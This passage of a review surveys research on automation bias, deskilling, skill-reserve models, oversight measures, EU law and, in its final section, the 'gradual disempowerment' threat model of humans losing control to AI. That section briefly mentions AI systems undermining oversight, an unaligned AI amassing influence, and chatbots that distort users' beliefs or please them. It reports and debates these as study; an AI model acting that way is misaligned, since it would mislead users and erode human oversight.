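| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker keeps almost no human skill because skill adds little while the checker works. If its reviewers were as skilled as those in the organisation with the weakest checker, it would catch about 99.9% of errors instead of 99.3%. The same improvement in skill would raise detection with the weakest checker from about 53% to 86.8%. The earlier models of vigilance concerned whether people make the effort to check. In this model, reviewers do their best, but the organisation has decided that improving their skill isn't worthwhile.

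This result holds only if people add information while the checker is working. It also assumes that the two sources are independent, which was not true of the radiologists and software that read the same X-rays. If reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag less than about 2.3% of good items, better automated checking can make human skill more valuable over some range. This does not happen when the checker already catches at least half the errors without trained reviewers.

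The strongest checker is still the best choice on average. In the simulation, checkers are unavailable a fifth of the time, and the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors overall, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organisation that cares mainly about total losses should therefore choose the stronger checker, but one that cannot tolerate a short period of heavy losses needs a separate rule for interruptions.

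Such a rule may be inexpensive. Requiring enough skill to catch at least half of errors whenever the checker fails adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strongest checker. That organisation's total cost would still be about a third lower than that of the organisation with the intermediate checker. Reviewers can also flag more items during an interruption. If they wrongly flag 20% of good items instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of the interruption instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill, but they hold up four times as many good items.

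Liability also affects how many errors an organisation catches. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, less than half the share it would catch if it bore all the harm.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation may plan to train people once its checker fails, but until the training takes effect it has only the skill it already holds. Gan and Gan give a formula for the minimum:

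skill held at the start ≥ skill required ÷ q^(L−1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before new training starts to help. Suppose the organisation needs a skill level of 1, q is 0.9 and L is 4. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729, so it meets the requirement only in the first period. To meet it in all four periods, it needs to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

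The required reserve grows quickly as training takes longer to help. If it took eight periods, the organisation would need to start at about 2.09. The requirement is lower if some trainees are already due to qualify, or if people get practice from working by hand during the interruption.

The required level of expertise depends on what share of errors the organisation wants people to catch unaided. To catch 90% of errors while wrongly flagging 5% of good items, people need a d′ of 2.926, whose square is 8.56. Untrained people have a squared d′ of 0.25 in the simulation, so expertise must add 8.31. The organisation with the intermediate checker has only 2.46. With a four-period wait, it would need about 11.4.

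A real organisation would have to measure these quantities, and small tests are too imprecise. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 bad items and 100 good ones can distinguish 2.71 from 8.56 on the squared scale, but cannot detect a typical loss of skill over one period. Average uptime is also not enough to determine the value of skill, because skill is worth more in long interruptions, which give the organisation time to benefit from rebuilding it, than in frequent short ones with the same total downtime.

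### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

Gan and Gan treat an organisation's expertise as a single stock, while Singh and colleagues consider which employees would get practice. They study workers who do a task worse than AI, so involving them lowers output today and helps only by building their skill.

Singh and colleagues separate two kinds of progress in AI. Capability is how good its output is when it works, and reliability is how often it works. Greater reliability makes skill harder to preserve because workers learn partly by taking over when AI fails. At the learning rates in their numerical examples, a firm needs to route about 57% of the work through workers to preserve their skill when AI fails 45% of the time, and about 92% when it fails 5% of the time.

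If workers cannot move to another employer, the firm values their skill only as a fallback. It gives the most practice to the least skilled, who gain more from each hour of it and whose wages rise less as they improve. It wants workers who can cope when AI fails, but has no reason to make them more skilled than that. The firm provides less practice when AI is more reliable, but more capable AI does not change the amount, because workers' skill matters only when AI is off.

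Singh and colleagues then let workers choose between two firms that pay the same wages and compete by offering jobs that build skill. Offering practice is now most useful for attracting people just below AI's level, because wages rise faster near the top and involving these people reduces output less. The firms therefore shift practice from the least skilled workers towards the most skilled of those whom AI still outperforms. A bank, for example, would give hard files to nearly expert officers and leave trainees to accept the program's recommendations.

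When workers can learn from AI, more capable AI encourages firms to provide practice because workers have more to learn. More reliable AI can either increase or reduce practice. In one numerical example, firms provide the most practice when AI fails about half the time, which is far too often for most commercial software.

The reversal is clearest in the model's final period, when firms no longer need a future fallback and want only to attract workers. In the first period, firms have both motives. If workers care little about which job builds more skill, a firm provides less practice than it would if they could not leave, because a rival may benefit from its training. Singh and colleagues prove these results in their model but do not test them on real firms. Researchers could test the reversal by comparing who gets unaided work in places with many employers and in places with only one.

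### When shared knowledge declines

A worker who solves a hard problem may also teach others, for example by publishing the solution. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies what happens to a whole society when AI reduces the effort that produces such lessons.

In this model, people need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of what is wrong with the patient. Effort produces both, but the doctor decides how hard to work based only on the benefit for the current case. AI that gives good advice about individual patients therefore reduces effort, and the next generation of doctors inherits less general knowledge. Their own effort is then less rewarding, because facts about a patient are of little use to someone who does not understand disease.

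The stock of general knowledge, X, changes to X′ in the next period:

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

The variable e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much each unit of effort teaches the others. The last term, Σ², represents change in the world, which makes old knowledge less accurate. Without new effort, X shrinks every period.

General knowledge can collapse to zero if people cut their effort sharply enough when it becomes less rewarding. The critical elasticity of effort is 4, at which a 1% fall in the return to effort reduces effort by about 4%. When general knowledge is already very low and halves, keeping it steady takes a quarter as much effort as before. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and knowledge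 keeps falling.

When the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a high level of it as long as AI accuracy stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, general knowledge collapses regardless of its starting level. When the elasticity is below 4, this collapse does not occur, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. In this case, under a technical condition, welfare rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

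Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might want to deliberately make AI's advice less accurate. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. The case for this drastic remedy depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured.

### Objections to knowledge collapse

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people who stop sharing what they learn impose a cost on others, but doubt that this leads to collapse. They object to the fixed division between two kinds of knowledge, the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge, and the reliance on an unmeasured elasticity. They add that people often raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that a cap on accuracy is politically unrealistic.

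The objection that AI can produce general knowledge is strong because, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, AI already helps scientists design proteins. In an extension of their model where AI adds directly to general knowledge, that knowledge can still fall to a low level, but no longer to zero. The level depends on how much AI contributes.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people may put the effort they save into harder problems and share those solutions instead. If this happened widely, the mechanism would fail. They propose measuring how much people reduce their effort as AI becomes more accurate. The threshold of 4 refers to how effort responds to its reward, so researchers would also need to measure how much AI reduces that reward.

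Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for assuming identical cohorts, with no overlap between generations and no differences in what people want. Under the model's own equation, a group that kept learning and sharing regardless of the reward would prevent general knowledge from reaching zero, although knowledge could still settle at a low level. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly say that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less elastic.

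The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found that questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, reports that monthly questions fell from over 200,000 at their 2014 peak to about 1,400 in July 2026, though the decline began before language models. Programmers may still be sharing the same lessons in company chats and internal documents, but researchers cannot easily count these exchanges and outsiders cannot easily read them.

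### Testing the assumptions

All these models depend on how fast skill fades, and the researchers chose their rates instead of estimating them from data on workers using AI. In Caosun and Aral's model, a κ of 0.3 means half of any eventual loss occurs within about 2.3 years. If κ were 0.2, the manager in the earlier example would leave the worker with a total value of 10.07, more than without AI, so there would be no trap. The colonoscopy studies cannot establish the rate because their findings conflict on whether doctors lost any skill.

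Caosun and Aral also assume that people lose and regain skill at the same rate, and that using AI never builds skill. The customer-support agents who worked faster during outages are a possible counterexample to the second assumption. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their results do not apply where AI teaches its users, or where people gain valuable new skills as they lose old ones.

Most of the models also hold the quality of AI fixed while skill changes over several years, which is hard to defend given how fast AI is improving. In the earlier example, raising α from 1 to 1.5 would lead the patient worker to use AI three times as much. Output would settle at 1.047, above its level before AI, but skill would fall to 0.625. Better AI can therefore turn a long-run loss of output into a gain while leaving people less able to work without it.

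Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff, where AI takes over more tasks each year. The extension uses the April 2026 version of the model, which Caosun and Aral have since revised. In the baseline, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it no longer has enough senior staff for the work AI cannot do. The loss reaches 1.5% of its tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. These dates depend on how fast AI acquires experts' unwritten knowledge, which Catrinescu calls the model's least certain quantity, so they are better read as an example of how late the loss could appear than as a forecast.

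Skill loss can also be efficient. If the AI failed and the worker with the better tool had to work alone, output would fall from 1.047 to 0.625. With AI use held at the same level, long-run average output would still exceed the old output of 1 as long as the AI was unavailable less than a ninth of the time. Few firms would keep software that failed more often than that, so by this measure most would be right to let the skill decline.

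But this calculation counts only lost output. A bank can catch up later if it processes fewer loans for a day, but the harm from a cancer that a hospital misses often can't be undone. If each unit of output lost during a failure did ten times as much damage, the break-even point would fall from 11% of the time to about 1.2%.

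## What keeps human judgement working, and what the law requires

To preserve human judgement, an organisation can discourage people from deferring to software and have them practise their skills. In the flight experiment, ordering students to verify every instruction did not reliably reduce errors. Researchers have since tested stronger measures against automation bias. Aviation and nuclear power have used measures against deskilling for longer, but fewer trials have tested them.

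### Deciding before seeing the advice

The bank could hide the program's recommendation until the officer has recorded a decision. The officer then has to read the accounts, and any disagreement with the program is a reason to look again. The bank also gains a record of what its officers would have decided alone.

Deciding first does not always protect people from wrong advice, as the Milan mammography experiment showed, but it may do more for their skill. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model. These students did no better at the time, but they gained the most on a later task without the model.

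Deciding before seeing the program's answer uses up most of the time that the software was supposed to save. If an officer needs 20 minutes for a file alone and five with the program, deciding first takes the full 20 minutes, plus a little more for the comparison. A bank might therefore use this method only for large loans or a random sample.

### Prompts that force thought

Deciding first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three kinds in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but in a quarter of the pictures it failed to recognise the ingredient that mattered.

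Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All pictures | Pictures where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with an immediate explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

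With forcing, people followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, down from 64%, but they still did much worse on those pictures than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the pictures where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a bad suggestion does more harm than rejecting a good one.

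The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to do better when the advice was wrong if they were using designs they liked and trusted less. People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to gain more. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of their answers that were fully correct, including the choice of the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. For other people it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

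Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

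People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who had no prompt. In one adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without prompts, contradicting the raw averages. The results are therefore less encouraging than the paper's abstract, which calls the assumptions prompt the most effective at reducing overreliance. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, so an organisation that asks staff which prompt they prefer could choose the wrong one.

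Kewenig and colleagues had better results when they prompted workers at the start of the task. In their experiment, 297 office workers each wrote two briefs with AI. For the first brief, half had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. That half wrote better briefs, and kept the advantage on the second brief without being prompted. They also found the work more demanding and the AI less helpful. The experiment measured writing quality, so it does not show whether these workers would have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

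### Why explanations often fail

An explanation is supposed to let people see where the software has gone wrong. In the meal experiment, it listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so if the AI had missed the rice, rice would not be on the list. Yet people given an immediate explanation picked the right ingredient in only 8% of those pictures.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely examine each explanation, and instead form a general opinion of how competent the software is. The presence of an explanation can then be enough to increase their trust. Telling participants when the AI was unsure did not work significantly better than the plain explanation.

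Explanations are more promising when they make an answer quick to check. In Milan, highlighting the relevant part of the mammogram roughly halved how often radiologists followed altered advice. A link to the payment that the program counted as sales would probably help the bank's officer more than three paragraphs on why the bakery is creditworthy. But a link cannot reveal evidence the program overlooked, and every explanation takes time to read.

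### Planted errors

A bank could also plant known errors in some files, which would give officers something to find and let the bank measure how many they catch. If it planted 200 errors and officers caught 160, the catch rate would be 80%, give or take about six percentage points. If it relied on real errors instead, and 1% of files had one, it would need about 20,000 files to get 200 errors, and it still wouldn't know which ones everyone had missed.

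Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, and Gan and Gan cite similar practices in software testing and reactor training. The case for planting errors in office work is still mostly theoretical. The payment scheme described earlier shows that planted errors can make vigilance affordable in a model, but it doesn't show that loan officers would respond as the model assumes.

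If the bank planted errors in 5% of files and the program was wrong on 1% of the others, more than four-fifths of the errors would be planted. Officers might learn to recognise the planted errors, or become good at finding only the kinds of error the bank had thought to plant. The bank would also have to remove every planted error before it affected a customer.

### Answering for how a decision was made

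If a bank judges a loan officer only by results, the officer can easily defend a bad loan by saying the program recommended it. That defence is weaker if the officer has to explain how they reached the decision, including what they checked and why they trusted the recommendation.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who did not. This supports accountability in general, but does not show that judging the process works better than judging the result. In a theoretical paper described by the University of Bath, Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues argue that managers are most likely to use generative AI for reflection when they know they will have to justify their decisions, but the researchers have not tested this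 in a trial.

Writing justifications takes time, and people can invent them afterwards. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared would presumably have written sincere but false reports. A reviewer could pick a few decisions at random, ask the officer about each one soon after it was made, and compare the answers with a log of the pages the officer opened.

A more direct test is to ask people to explain the work itself. For example, an academic conference could require an author of each paper to explain it on video. If authors could still use AI, this would test whether they understand the work rather than whether they did all of it.

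An author could still read out an AI-written script. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but experts would need a great deal of time to question every author at a large conference. A bank has an easier task, because a senior officer can question a junior one about a single loan in five minutes.

### Minimum practice without the software

None of these measures will help an officer who no longer knows how to assess a loan. The most direct remedy is to require regular practice, as some safety-critical industries already do. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. Every year, operators must also pass an operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if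 necessary.

US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. This rule probably misses the skills most at risk. Casner's pilots had more trouble with navigation than with hand-flying, and three landings give little practice at navigation. The reactor rule has a similar weakness, because it counts hours at the controls even if the operator spends a quiet shift watching automatic systems.

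Measuring how much people practise is also harder than requiring them to do it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA was not well positioned to determine how often pilots flew by hand, and had no process to ensure that pilots who monitored automation stayed proficient at flying without it.

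Studies of pilots link recent practice to better flying, but they do not show how much practice is enough. The bank would have to test its officers to set its own minimum amount of practice. The minimum would have to be higher if retraining is slow, because the officers' existing skill has to last until new training takes effect.

Suppose an officer takes four times as long to assess a file without the program. Assessing 5% of files this way would increase total working time by 15%. The officer may also make more mistakes than the program, and customers should not be harmed by the officer's practice. The bank can avoid this by running the program afterwards and having someone examine any disagreement before the decision goes out. The officer then also learns quickly about possible mistakes.

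### Simulators, rotation and AI-free periods

Simulation lets people practise without risking harm. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. An organisation would have to check, task by task, whether simulation prepares people for the full range of real cases.

For the bank, simulation could simply mean old loan files with the outcomes hidden. A trainee could assess a bakery's accounts from eight years ago and learn a minute later whether it repaid the loan. This would make up for the slow feedback that makes lending hard to learn. The bank would have to choose the files carefully, because it does not know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

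Rotation spreads practice across a team. If the Finnish accounting firm had given several accountants a turn at calculating depreciation by hand, it would have been less vulnerable when its one trained accountant left. But rotation also means that people spend time on work a specialist could do faster, and each may get too little practice to become good at it.

In an AI-free period, the whole organisation works without the software for a day or a week. This can also reveal outdated manuals and records that only the program can open. A bank can postpone routine loans for a day, but a hospital should not withhold a tool that finds more cancers just to keep its doctors in practice. They could practise on recorded cases instead.

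There is little direct evidence on rotation or AI-free periods. The contrast between the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies might mean that people need a long break from software rather than occasional days without it, but the studies differed in too many ways to establish this.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in naming automation bias. It does so in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and for scoring people's creditworthiness. These rules would cover the bank's program if it scored the bakery's owners as individuals, but probably not if it scored only a company.

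According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since training on automation bias did not reduce omission errors in the second flight experiment.

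Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Requiring separate checks makes sense because students who worked in pairs in the flight experiment made about as many errors as those who worked alone.

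Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work. The bank could appoint an officer who was an expert in 2027 and never test that officer's skills again.

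Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them.

| Type of system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and personal credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs its program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to follow these rules. The amendment also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough.

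Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the rest were still in development. Such standards could give inspectors a way to measure whether oversight is "effective".

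### The right to a human decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but under the first two, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

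Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. European data protection authorities have said that token involvement is not enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank may therefore still be subject to Article 22 even if an officer approves two hundred recommendations in a morning. The article protects the applicant but does not directly help the officer stay in practice.

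### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Requiring it makes matters worse, because a government can present a faulty system as safe on the grounds that an official has the final say. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it.

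Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system.

People do sometimes correct software, as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did. Green's claim therefore does not hold everywhere, but this example is compatible with the proposal, since the county could have presented its results as evidence.

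Defenders of oversight also argue that, besides catching errors, it lets a refused applicant explain their circumstances to an official and makes someone answerable for the decision. Robodebt showed the harm that can result when an agency removes its officers and leaves people to disprove a debt themselves. But an official who cannot understand or change the result offers an applicant very little, so this defence also depends on competent officials.

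A third reply is that the AI Act requires more than a human signature. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, so on a strict reading a provider could not lawfully sell one whose errors nobody can catch. If regulators accept a job title and a training certificate as proof of effective oversight, Green's criticism will apply to the Act as well. Requiring test results would answer much of that criticism.

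### A test an organisation can run

Gan and Gan set out how to measure whether people can check work without their usual software. A bank could adapt their method as follows:

1. Choose the errors that matter, such as one-off income counted as sales.
2. Collect files that officers have not seen, with answers that independent experts have agreed. Plant errors if there are too few real ones.
3. Have officers judge some files with the program and comparable files without it. Record both the errors they miss and the good files they wrongly flag.
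4. Run the program alone on the same files.
5. Repeat the test with new files every few months, and log how much unaided work each officer has done in between.

Counting only the errors that officers catch can hide a decline. Suppose a team reviews 100 bad files and 400 good ones each year without the program. In the first year, they catch 50 of the bad files and wrongly flag 20 good ones. In the second, they catch 60 but wrongly flag 60. They seem to have improved, but their ability to tell good files from bad has fallen from 1.65 to 1.29 on the d′ index used earlier. A fall of this size could still be due to chance, so the bank would need a larger test or several more rounds before concluding that its officers had lost skill.

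Testing the program by itself can reveal an unnoticed decline in its accuracy, which might happen, for instance, if applicants' accounts have changed since its developers built it. The test also helps explain poor results when officers use the program. If officers and the program each do well alone but together catch fewer errors than those results would predict, the officers may be deferring to the program, or both may be missing the same errors. If officers do badly without the program, the log shows whether they have had enough practice.

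## The argument that many small delegations could end human control

If a bank's officers fail such a test, the bank can retrain them or hire others, and its customers can go elsewhere. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a whole society may not have such options. If banks, newspapers, ministries and armies keep handing decisions to AI, people could permanently lose their influence over how society runs, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

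### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from why institutions serve people. Laws and elections are part of the reason, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions also do so because they need people's work and judgement. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it suffers if it treats them badly enough that they strike, emigrate or refuse orders. Culture has had a similar limit, because a belief that stopped its followers from feeding themselves would not have lasted long.

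AI could remove this need. If software does the clerks' work better and more cheaply, the government loses little when they strike.

Competition then rewards whoever delegates most. A bank whose officers read every file has higher costs than a rival that leaves the files to a program. A country whose generals insist on making each decision themselves may fear a neighbour that decides faster. All of them might prefer less delegation, but any that holds back alone falls behind.

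People's influence over the economy, culture and the state would weaken together. People without wages have less money to spend on newspapers and political campaigns. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to them. Articles and videos made by AI may also persuade them that delegating even more decisions is sensible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise predicts that people who lose economic leverage will lose political influence.

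The last premise is that people could not get their influence back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence from disempowerment. People are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A bank that cannot assess a loan without its program depends on the program, but it can still change its lending rules or buy another program. Kulveit and colleagues think a society could lose even these options. They think the result could be extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a great deal of resources.

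The research on organisations bears on some of these premises much more than on others.

| Premise | What the evidence from organisations adds |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Nothing: none of the studies measured how states treat citizens |
| AI removes that need | Some: AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors, but people still set the goals |
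| Competition rewards those who delegate most | Mixed: AI made consultants and support agents faster, but Ford hired veteran engineers to improve its cars |
| Influence over the economy, culture and the state weakens together | Nothing direct |
| People cannot regain their influence | Some on skill: one accounting firm needed about two years to relearn a task. Nothing on political influence |

Much of the argument depends on the first premise, so that premise needs independent support. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil money instead of taxes on their citizens' work, and often give little weight to what those citizens want. Norway is an obvious exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the need that helped create them. But Norway still needs its citizens for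 nearly everything except the oil money, so it is only weak evidence of what would happen if a state hardly needed them.

### Enfeeblement

An older version of the worry is about lost ability. Andrew Critch and David Krueger listed "human enfeeblement" as a type of risk in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They worried especially that people with weaker judgement would mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations, and proposed tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory to detect any decline. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", who no longer know how to maintain their own civilisation.

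Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this might happen in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). As AI makes society faster and more complicated, relying on AI even more may be the only workable way to manage it. People would then have little reason to learn difficult skills, and eventually nobody would understand how civilisation works. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which people drift through space on a ship where machines do everything. The same kind of loop occurred at the Finnish accounting firm, but for a whole society it is still a prediction unsupported by measurements.

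Enfeeblement and the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe can each occur without the other. A government could stop needing its clerks even if they all remained excellent at the job, and a country whose accountants have all forgotten how to calculate depreciation can still vote out its government. Skill matters to Kulveit and colleagues' argument mainly because people who want to take work back need somebody who can do it, or at least tell when the software is doing it badly.

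### What researchers have measured

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which involves having values that are one's own, being free to act on them, and being competent enough to do both. As evidence that AI can reduce competence, it cites the Polish colonoscopy study, though the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no such decline. It also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

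The report's claims about society as a whole are much more cautious. It mentions the argument that people with weaker decision-making skills could become unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that many individual losses might add up until they cross a threshold. It calls these possibilities "highly speculative" and notes that researchers lack methods to detect such effects. Its chapter on loss of control covers AI systems that actively undermine oversight, and mentions passive loss of control, where people rely on AI too much, only in a footnote.

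In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. An automated tool rated each conversation for the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Risks were more common in conversations about relationships or health than in technical ones.

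In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed over that time. Users approved of the conversations with these risks more often than average. This gives some support to the premise about competition, since a company that trains its chatbot to please users may make the problem worse. But the transcripts seldom show what people did afterwards, and they come from consumers, so they are weak evidence of how organisations use AI.

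### Would AI advisers warn people?

In most of this debate, an AI system is called aligned if it does what its developer or user intends. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the web forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the scenario is plausible if developers can align each system at little extra cost. People losing influence could ask an AI what was about to happen and what to do about it. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies the point to the heads of the leading governments and AI companies, who could have truthful AI advisers cleverer than any person and would have strong reason to listen to them before losing power.

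Steven Byrnes, another researcher, thought this argument had merit but was unsure, because of what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that satisfies the wishes of unwise people does not make them wise. Someone may want to avoid conflict or leave a cherished belief unquestioned, and an AI that respects those wishes is following instructions even if the person ends up worse off. Developers could instead build an AI that pushes people to reflect, but then it would be steering its users, who would be less clearly in control.

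Kulveit replied by asking whom the advisers would serve. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may come to approve whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would neglect the state's formal duty to protect its people.

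Experience with ordinary warnings suggests that good advice is often not enough, because people also have to recognise it as good and have a reason to act on it. Robodebt went ahead despite legal advice against it, and radiologists in the second Swedish screening trial called back few of the women whom only the AI had flagged.

Humans may keep control even if only some people listen to their AI advisers. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion quoted an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and uses all of it to shape the future, while people hold 99% and use a tenth of their share that way. The AI then gets 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence. People lose some control once but keep most of it. The participant thought the same might apply when some people ignore their AI advisers, since those who listen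 would keep their share. But if only one person in a hundred listened, people might keep only a hundredth of their control.

### Can owners and voters take decisions back?

People can have influence without earning wages. Davidson points out that some people would still own companies and land, and could have AI invest the income for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. People would also still be the ones paying for films, news and other culture, so producers would have to offer what they wanted.

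Fabien Roger, who also works on AI safety, asked on LessWrong how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end a policy that left voters starving. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies that would let AI agents hold resources, makes a similar point about its own plan. It predicts that people will keep the power to vote and regulate, so it presents taxes and politics as the remedies.

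Kulveit answered that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them. People who live on investments or state payments instead of wages have more to lose if the state stops protecting them. As a colleague put it, a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Kulveit also noted that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has little say over the money.

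Another participant objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and James II lost the throne in a revolution. The example shows that formal power can outlast real power, but it is weak evidence that real power can be lost without a fight.

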